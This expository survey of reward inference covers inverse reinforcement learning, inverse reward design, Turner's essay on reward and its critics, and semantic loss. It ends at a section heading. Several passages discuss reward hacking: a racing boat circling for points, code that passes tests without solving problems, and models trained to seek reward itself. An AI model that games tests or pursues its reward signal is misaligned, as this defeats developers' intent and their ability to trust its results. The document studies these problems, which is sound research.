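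Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns the reward into a policy. The pair explains the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward can explain any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help identify the reward. If a machine then acts on the person's behalf, it will fall short of the best outcome under some reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

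An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

- The planner follows the policy regardless of the reward, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
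- The planner minimises immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Given a program for the policy, each of these takes only a few more lines of code. Any explanation of the policy also yields a program for it, by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program, and the absurd ones are close to the minimum length. Anyone with a sensible explanation can also reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, which gives the same behaviour with the opposite reward and is hardly any longer.

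Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language whose basic operations are short. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and centuries of work have produced no simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes.

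These points show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than it needs to be. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it may well contain something like human goals and planning. Likewise, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe may be the shortest way to generate a record of events, even though they contain information the record lacks, since they also determine what would have happened if things had gone differently.

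The result about opposite rewards still holds despite this objection, though perhaps in a weaker form. If each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability and reversing the reward adds ten bits, the opposite reward starts with about a thousandth of the original reward's probability. But the number of added bits depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

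Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People seem to share many of them, which would explain why they often agree about each other's motives. Writing a reward is also human behaviour, so inferring what a designer wanted from a written objective requires an assumption about how designers choose rewards.

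### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning is perfect, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various irrationalities. When the learner knew which irrationality a person had, the type made some difference to how well it inferred the reward, but wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to see. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

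An error about which options were available can be even more harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who never had a real chance to assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst for the true reward among the options the robot assumes were available. The robot treats it as the best and learns roughly the opposite reward. Other errors of this type do much less harm.

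Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the reward by a list of parameters, with true values $\theta^*$ and inferred values $\tilde\theta$, and prove that under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

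The bound on the squared error is proportional to the average KL divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$ in the states the person visits. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters, has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed policy can produce a huge error in the reward. The example that proves this gives the person quirks at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

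They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner inferred the pad's position from a policy fitted to their play. The learner's error fell as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the fitted policy.

In contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for the standard planning models even the slightest error in the discount factor removes any useful guarantee. In the delivery example, suppose a person has the robot's original reward, uses a discount factor of 0.89 and goes through the warehouse. A learner that assumes this person plans perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9 could infer the original reward shaped with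 a potential of −1,000 at the warehouse and 0 elsewhere. This shaped reward gives −900 for reaching the warehouse and 1,010 for delivering a full order from there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the warehouse route still returns 9. With the person's actual discount factor, it returns −900 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.1, so driving straight to the customer is better under the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the environment's transition probabilities. A wrong $\beta$ is harmless, since it only changes the scale of the reward. They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This can happen when an agent is nearly indifferent between options. With $\beta=1$, a courier who values the warehouse route 0.01 more than the direct one takes it 50.25 percent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less takes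 it 49.75 percent of the time. If we confused these couriers, either would lose only 0.01 in reward per trip, but they are opposites under Skalse and Abate's measure because it ignores the scale of a reward.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad, so it could not choose a strange reward like −900 and 1,010. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward and ask what could go wrong in the worst case. They acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is still allowed. How far one can trust an inferred reward therefore depends largely on how much one already knew about its form.

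### Beyond the training data

The data behind a training objective never cover every possible input. Alignment researchers have disagreed about what this means for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. At each point in a text, its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token (a word or word fragment). One could describe the objective as "predict the next word", as "predict the next word of typical internet text from 2019", or as "predict the next word of a text drawn at random from the training set". The last description is closest to what OpenAI did, but it gives no score for text outside the training set, so under that description GPT-3 can't do badly at its objective on a new prompt.

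A language model may be given a prompt that looks like the start of a news report dated 2035. Nobody has written the rest, so there is no actual next word to compute a loss against. The best continuation is probably science fiction if the objective was to predict 2019 internet text, but it is a serious forecast if the objective was to predict whatever really comes next. One response is to accept that there is no fact about which of these was the objective. Researchers can then ask what kind of model the developers hoped to get, and why they expected this training to produce it.

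CoinRun is different because its formula does cover the new situation. An agent that runs past a moved coin scores badly, even though running to the right scored as well as seeking the coin on the training levels. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited demonstrations place no constraint on the rewards of unreachable moves, and picking up a coin in the middle of a level was unreachable during training. Moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels made it reachable, which is presumably why such a small change helped so much.

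Logical rules can leave ties like this too, since a network may satisfy every rule while giving the rules' concepts the wrong meanings. Behaviour can also spread to settings where nobody rewarded it, as one chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins did.

### Whether a loss represents a goal

Alex Turner rejects the idea that a reward describes a goal at all. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The argument has five main premises:

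1. Reward affects a network only by changing its weights. Nothing in this process copies the reward function into the network as something to pursue.
2. Each update mostly strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin was processing images of rubbish at the time, so training strengthens its habits of recognising and picking up rubbish. It can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them.
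3. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward.
4. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require far more exploration than is possible in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.
5. An agent that already cares about clearing up rubbish, and understands that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about, has a reason not to press it.

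Turner concludes that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward, and that a reward function doesn't express how good outcomes are. He thinks designers should stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and ask what kind of thinking each reward would produce. His main precedent is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not lead to animals that pursue fitness for its own sake.

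The CoastRunners boat found an unintended way to score, but it may simply have learned to steer towards targets, so its behaviour does not show that it was pursuing reward itself. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner explains that the original essay was about whether agents come to pursue the reward signal itself.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the main reply in the comments on the essay. He agrees that trained policies are probably not purely optimising anything. But he argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the first policy over time. The third premise describes a tie, and Christiano thinks a tie between these two policies would require a reward function perfectly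 aligned with the task. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gives the example of a model trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will score highest.

Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answers that training does not always select the higher-scoring policy. Regularisation, which penalises some solutions regardless of their reward, can favour a policy that scores slightly lower. An agent that already wants to complete tasks may also avoid the experiences that would change what it wants.

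The second premise looks weaker for language models. They are first trained on text about rewards, tests and graders, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner acknowledged in his 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed this case. The argument is also weaker for systems that plan by searching for actions with a high predicted reward, since their designers have made reward the target. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target in a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

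If Turner is right, the objective still determines which behaviour scores best, but that behaviour is a poor guide to the goals a trained system ends up with. Predicting the system would also require knowing its starting point, its training data and the order in which it learned things. If Christiano is right, all the places where the objective departs from the designer's intention matter, because strong training will tend to push the system towards them. Errors in the grading would then be among the most important things to recover.

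The abstention experiments by Jha and colleagues provide evidence for both views. Models abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher, as the optimum predicts, but what Granite learned from a single mathematics objective depended on whether it had already learned to abstain.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, combines the two approaches. The model estimates how strongly training selects for a pattern of thought from the actions the pattern would lead to and how much those actions help the pattern persist into deployment. The objective matters because it affects which actions help. However, patterns that lead to the same actions in training are selected equally, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that they can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. A designer can use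 a recovered objective to find behaviours that would score better than the intended one, and then check how often training gives the system a chance to discover them.

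## Inferring the designer's intent from a written reward

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the reward a designer intended from the one they wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to behaviour they would consider good in the environment they have in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her reward gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

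### A model of the designer

In IRD, the reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, but the weights that express what she wants are $w^*$. The model gives the probability that she writes a particular reward:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right)$$

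Here $\pi$ describes how the robot drives in the training environment under the written reward, and the expectation is how much Alice would truly value that driving. The number $\beta$ sets how good she is at designing rewards. At zero she picks a reward at random, and as $\beta$ grows she becomes almost certain to pick one of the best. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to choosing a reward instead of a move.

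Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over 6 cells of dirt and one over 4 cells of grass. Alice writes a reward that subtracts 1 point per dirt cell and 3 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route. The only other reward she considered subtracts 1 point for every cell, which would send the robot over the grass. If she actually minds a grass cell twice as much as a dirt cell, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −8. With $\beta=1$, the probability that she writes the first reward is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8})$, or 0.88. If she minds the two kinds of cell equally, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 0.12. A robot that began with even odds on these two possibilities would now be 88 percent sure that she minds grass more.

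This calculation does not use the 3-point penalty. Any penalty above 1.5 points per grass cell would have produced the same route and conclusion, because the model uses only the behaviour that a reward produces in the training environment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In formal models of this inference, a speaker chooses words for an imagined listener who takes them literally, and the real listener works out what such a speaker probably meant. Alice is like the speaker because she writes her reward for a robot that will take it literally.

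The comparison also shows a weakness in the model. Suppose Alice had written a penalty of 100 points for lava. The robot would have driven the same way on the training map, so the penalty would count as no evidence in the model, even though most people would take it as a clear sign that she wanted the robot to avoid lava.

### Computing the posterior

Bayes' rule turns the designer model into a probability for each candidate true reward $w$:

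$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi_v\right)dv$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability, $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the robot's route under Alice's reward, and $\tilde\phi_v$ is the same average under another reward $v$ she could have written. The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ is necessary because some candidates give every route a high reward. Without it, a candidate that gives 100 points for any route would seem to explain Alice's choice very well, even though it gives her no reason to prefer one written reward to another.

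This term is the hard part to compute. It covers every reward that Alice could have written, and for each of them someone has to work out how the robot would drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of written rewards, plus the candidate itself. The other sums over possible routes instead of possible rewards:

$$Z(w)=\left(\int\exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

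This inference is equivalent to running the robot on the training map, treating the resulting route as $\beta$ demonstrations by Alice, and applying inverse reinforcement learning. The limits on inferring a reward from behaviour therefore also apply here.

### Lavaland

The training map has no lava, so no route crosses lava, whichever reward Alice writes. Two candidate rewards that differ only on lava therefore have the same numerator and normalising term. They give Alice's reward the same likelihood, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If the robot initially gives equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10 points, it still does so after reading her reward.

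On a new map, the robot can reach the target by crossing two dirt cells and one lava cell or by taking a detour over six dirt cells. Alice's reward happens to give lava a value of 0.

| Route | Alice's reward | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | −12 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −12 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

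A robot drives through the lava if it follows Alice's reward literally. It also does so if it maximises the average over the candidate rewards, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Knowing that it is uncertain helps the robot only if it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

The result of worst-case planning depends on where each candidate reward puts its zero. Suppose route A earns 5 points under one candidate and 2 under another, while route B earns 3 under both. The worst case is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the planner chooses B. But if we measure rewards relative to route A, then A always scores 0 and B scores −2 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, so the planner chooses A. The planner will choose whichever route is used as the zero point unless another route beats it under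 every candidate.

The researchers tried three reference points. Setting the reward at the starting position to zero makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. Using the average features of the training route worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also found it much safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route, because the robot works from a limited sample of candidate rewards, and a single candidate is unlikely to contain the worst value for every type of terrain.

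Their experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell when it took the written reward literally and when it used IRD with worst-case planning. There were four versions:

- **Unforeseen terrain.** The robot has a label for each type of terrain, including lava, but lava never occurs in training.
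- **Disagreeing sensors.** Two sensors agree on all the training terrain. On the test maps, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** There is no label for lava. Each cell gives the robot 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer scores 1,000 examples of the known terrain (1 for target, 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass) and fits a linear reward to them.
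- **Classified observations.** A classifier first sorts each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on its output.

With labelled terrain, IRD reliably kept the robot off the lava. It also reduced visits to cells that registered as targets on only one sensor. A reward based on either sensor explains the training behaviour equally well, so these cells might be worth as little as grass, while a real target has a high reward under both.

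The results on raw observations were much the same, which is more impressive because nothing in the robot's input identifies lava. Many ways of weighting the 50 numbers produce the same driving on dirt and grass but score lava differently, and the worst-case planner avoids cells where the scores differ. The classified version was much harder for every method. The classifier has no category for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell as a target before the reward was applied.

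These experiments test the inference but not the assumption about people, because no human designed any of the rewards. The researchers chose the rewards at random in the labelled versions and set the scores themselves in the other two.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

A single reward reveals little about what even a perfect designer wants, because it shows only which behaviour she thinks is best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop. That flight leaves by day, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the program later buys one.

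In this method, Alice chooses between a few rewards at a time. In the example, one reward would select an overnight flight for $6 and the other a daytime flight for $8. Neither is the flight she wants, but she prefers the second, so the program can infer that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2. Choosing the best of five rewards has only 5 possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is hers.

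The program picks the question whose answer is likely to be most informative. It can also ask Alice to set the weights of one or two features with the others fixed. The researchers tested this on simulated flight shopping and on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. They measured regret in new environments, meaning the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. After as few as five questions, choosing from small sets of rewards gave lower regret than choosing from all the rewards at once, even when the sets were random. Well-chosen questions lowered regret further.

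The simulated Alice answered according to the same formula the program used to interpret her answers, with the same $\beta$, so real people's answers would probably be less informative. The method doesn't solve the lava problem either. As Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, it can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, because no choice of reward would change how the robot treats that feature there.

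Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a related idea on real people. Designers normally look for one reward that works in all the training environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate reward $\tilde\theta_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$, then combine the rewards as independent pieces of evidence about the true one:

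$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)$$

Thirty people used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, and 60 others did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried writing a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average, and the result had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Some of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied the inference to the single rewards, but the separate rewards still did better.

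The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every map contained all five, people had to weigh all five at once with either method, and the two methods did about equally well. When few rewards produced the desired route on a map, people took longer to design a reward, but regret was lower afterwards because a reward that works on such a map leaves less ambiguity about the designer's intent.

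The participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so the study shows that people can translate a known behaviour into rewards more easily when they work on one environment at a time. It gives less evidence about whether they would have known what behaviour to ask for. Ratner and colleagues also had the robot plan with the average of the posterior, which would send it straight through the lava in the example above.

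### When the designer is mistaken

IRD assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment, but the CoastRunners score led the boat to circle in a lagoon. If we apply IRD to that score and treat the game as the training environment, we would infer that the designer probably wanted the boat to circle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the boat race as a case where points and winning were correlated when the reward was designed but not later. That interpretation works only if the environment the designers had in mind didn't include the lagoon. IRD can correct for situations that a designer never considered, but if a mistake in the reward was already producing bad behaviour in training, IRD will treat that behaviour as intended.

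Such mistakes do more harm when $\beta$ is high. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass and wrote her reward carelessly. The robot is 88 percent sure of the wrong conclusion with $\beta=1$ and 99.8 percent sure with $\beta=3$. The model also assumes errors are random, but people may make the same mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

Designers often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, but this is less of a problem for IRD. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can go badly wrong if people's judgements of a state even slightly reflect what it leads to. IRD uses only the behaviour that a written reward produces, so it doesn't treat a bonus for reaching the warehouse as evidence that Alice values warehouses, though it may still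 be unable to tell whether she does.

The robot also needs to know which environment Alice had in mind. Suppose its records wrongly list the map with the lava shortcut as her training map, and she could instead have chosen a reward that produced the detour. Her reward leads through the lava, so the robot treats her failure to penalise lava as deliberate. With $\beta=1$, the probability that lava is worth −10 falls from a third to about 0.1 percent. A planner that draws 100 candidates from the posterior would probably draw none that penalise lava, so it would drive into the lava.

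*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) considers designers who are wrong about how the environment works. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch, so no reward is correct under both her beliefs and the real environment. They conclude that this rules out methods such as IRD that look for a single true reward.

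The example works only if the reward is for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define rewards on states. Still, a designer's beliefs do affect the reward she writes, and IRD cannot represent a designer who misunderstands her own training environment.

Mechergui and Sreedharan infer which states the designer expects the robot to visit or avoid. Their program finds every policy that is optimal for the designer's reward in her model of the environment. It treats states that all of these policies visit as possible goals, and states that none of them visit as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a policy in the real environment that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there isn't one, it queries her about the states that cause the conflict.

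On five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the program asked an average of between 1.4 and 14.3 questions and took less than four minutes. A version of IRD violated an average of between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations, while the new method violated none. But this version of IRD skipped the Bayesian inference, gave fixed rewards to the possible goals and forbidden states, and asked no questions, so the comparison mainly shows that asking questions helps. The program also had complete access to the designer's mistaken model of the environment, which would be hard to get in practice.

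IRD can find the true reward only if it is among the candidates. Suppose the robot sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, and its candidates are weighted sums of the three. Lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. Any candidate that penalizes both lava and grass must then penalize the target too, so no candidate can penalize lava and grass while rewarding the target. In experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, a learner that wrongly assumed such a linear reward became confident but still had high regret in new environments. Worst-case planning doesn't protect against this, because a plan may score acceptably under every wrong candidate and still be bad under the true reward.

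### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would drive around a giant pot of gold. In the example with three possible values for lava, the detour loses 4 points on average. That loss seems reasonable to avoid a possible −12, but in Lavaland only one cell in 20 was unfamiliar. On a real street, almost everything differs from the training environment, and a robot that assumed the worst about all of it would hardly move.

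One answer is to adjust the degree of caution. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation $r$ with the proxy in the situations that some trusted reference policy visits. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. If the proxy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the true reward is on the same scale, the new policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

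$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is how often the policy takes each action in each state and $\chi^2$ measures how far this differs from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy picks equally often among three options, which the proxy scores at 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A policy that always picks the first option is guaranteed a gain of $1.22r-0.71\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This is positive only if $r$ is greater than 0.5. With a weaker correlation, following the proxy all the way could be worse than not using it.

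In tests on five environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalised departures from the reference policy. But it doesn't help with lava, because its guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward elsewhere can be arbitrarily bad.

Asking the designer is better when she is available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the most important use of the posterior, since it shows where the candidate rewards disagree. In the example, one question about lava would resolve the ambiguity. But the questions have to be about the new situation, and the robot has to notice the lava before reaching it.

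The remaining option is to give the robot a better prior. Alice's reward contains no information about lava, so reading it can't improve the robot's estimate of how bad lava is. A prior that accounted for the damage lava does to machines would assign a high probability to Alice wanting the robot to avoid lava.

### Language models

Language models are an obvious source of such background knowledge. A comment on the forum post *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* outlines how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour by having a language model predict what someone with given goals would do, then inverting the prediction. The same model could presumably estimate which rewards a designer is likely to have meant.

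Inferring the intent behind a language model's training objective is harder, because its developers seldom write the reward as a list of weights. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by one of the researchers who developed IRD, describes how the field moved from writing rewards by hand to learning them from human feedback. Computing the IRD posterior would also require working out how the model would behave under many alternative rewards, which could mean a separate training run for each.

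The reasoning still applies to the parts that people do write. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. If every passing program the developer had seen was a real solution, then "pass the tests" and "solve the problem" explain the reward equally well, as the two sensors did in Lavaland. A model that planned for both would avoid programs that pass only by recognising the tests.

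*The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses a similar gap. If a reward checks only correctness, and a model can answer correctly with or without following the user's other instructions, then answers that ignore those instructions are as optimal as answers that follow them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) compares such a reward to an incomplete contract, which people interpret using social norms and the law. Neither paper computes a posterior over what the developer wanted.

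Most recent methods for language models seem to address the same problem in other ways. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which cites IRD, limits how strongly a proxy reward influences the choice among sampled responses. This hedges against errors in the proxy without identifying them. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does infer a distribution over rewards, but from a model's behaviour.

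Programs that write rewards could make IRD more practical. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a reward that would train a policy to follow a given instruction. Such a system could record the environment it wrote each reward for, which IRD needs and human designers rarely document. It would also have the original instruction, which is more direct evidence of intent than the reward.

Language models can sometimes guess a designer's intent without formal inference. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race experiments, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told the goal and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure of progress. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 under the same conditions. Telling it to complete laps raised its score only to 22.0, so knowing the intent was not enough for it to act well.

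A good score on a hidden measure doesn't prove that a model has inferred the designer's intent either. In another grid, the hidden measure rewards agents for not resisting an interruption that shuts them down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, close to the maximum, because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

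## Turning a logical rule into a loss, and what the loss then accepts

Designers can sometimes write part of what they want as an exact rule. For example, a picture of a single handwritten digit shows exactly one of the digits 0 to 9, and a car must stop at a red light. When we know the rule, we don't have to guess what the designers intended, so we can check whether a loss built from the rule favours that behaviour.

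### From a rule to a loss

Suppose a network labels photographs as cat, dog or horse, with one output for each, and every photograph shows exactly one animal. Propositional logic joins true-or-false variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). In this notation the rule is

$$(C\lor D\lor H)\land\neg(C\land D)\land\neg(C\land H)\land\neg(D\land H)$$

The three variables have eight possible combinations of values, and three of these make the rule true. Suppose the network's outputs for one photograph are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. If we treat each output as the probability that its variable is true, independently of the others, the rule holds with probability

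$$0.7\times0.8\times0.9+0.3\times0.2\times0.9+0.3\times0.8\times0.1=0.504+0.054+0.024=0.582$$

Logicians call this calculation weighted model counting, a "model" being any combination of values that makes the formula true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the semantic loss of a formula $\alpha$ as the negative logarithm of this probability, up to a constant factor:

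$$L(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{x\models\alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the output for variable $i$, and $x\models\alpha$ means that the combination $x$ satisfies the formula $\alpha$. The loss for the photograph is $-\log 0.582$, or about 0.54.

The loss is zero whenever one output is 1 and the other two are 0, whichever animal gets the 1. In the example, raising the output for cat makes the rule more likely to hold, and raising either of the others makes it less likely. Training on this photograph therefore pushes the network towards a confident "cat", even if the photograph shows a dog. The rule contains no information about what the animals look like, so designers add the semantic loss to an ordinary loss on labelled examples.

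A rule with $n$ variables has $2^n$ combinations, too many to check when $n$ is large. Xu and colleagues first convert the rule into a circuit where "and" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition. This works only if the alternatives joined by "or" exclude each other and the parts joined by "and" share no variables. For the rule "cat or dog", adding the probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 would give 0.9, which double-counts the case where both are true. Rewriting the rule as "cat, or dog and not cat" gives the correct answer, 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.76. Computing the loss then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, although for some rules the conversion is hard.

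### The axioms behind the loss

Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only loss, apart from a constant factor, that meets a list of requirements. These are the main ones:

- A rule that is always true has a loss of zero.
- If one rule implies another, the stricter rule has at least as high a loss.
- For a single variable, the loss is the usual one for a label: $-\log p$ if the variable should be true and $-\log(1-p)$ if it should be false.
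- The losses of rules about separate variables add up.
- If two rules can't both be true, the value of $e^{-L}$ for "one or the other" is the sum of its values for the two rules.

The requirements about single and separate variables fix the loss of "cat, not dog, not horse" at $-\log 0.504$. The last requirement then adds 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024 to give 0.582. Much of the result depends on this last requirement, which would be odd to ask for unless one already thought of $e^{-L}$ as a probability. So the proof is less convincing as an argument that every sensible loss must take this form.

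It follows that equivalent formulas always have the same loss, since each implies the other and so neither can have the higher loss. A designer can therefore write the rule in any convenient form, and it also makes sense to ask which formula an existing loss corresponds to.

Fuzzy logic, a common alternative, lacks this property. One version computes "a and b" as $\max(0,a+b-1)$, "a or b" as $\min(1,a+b)$ and "not a" as $1-a$. With outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula for the animals has a truth value of 1, so there is nothing left to improve, but the equivalent formula "only cat, or only dog, or only horse" has a truth value of 0.4. Rewriting the rule would therefore change the objective even though the rule's meaning stayed the same. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the exactly-one rule and got no useful training signal from either, though one of the two, as printed, is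 true when exactly two outputs are true.

### What semantic loss achieved

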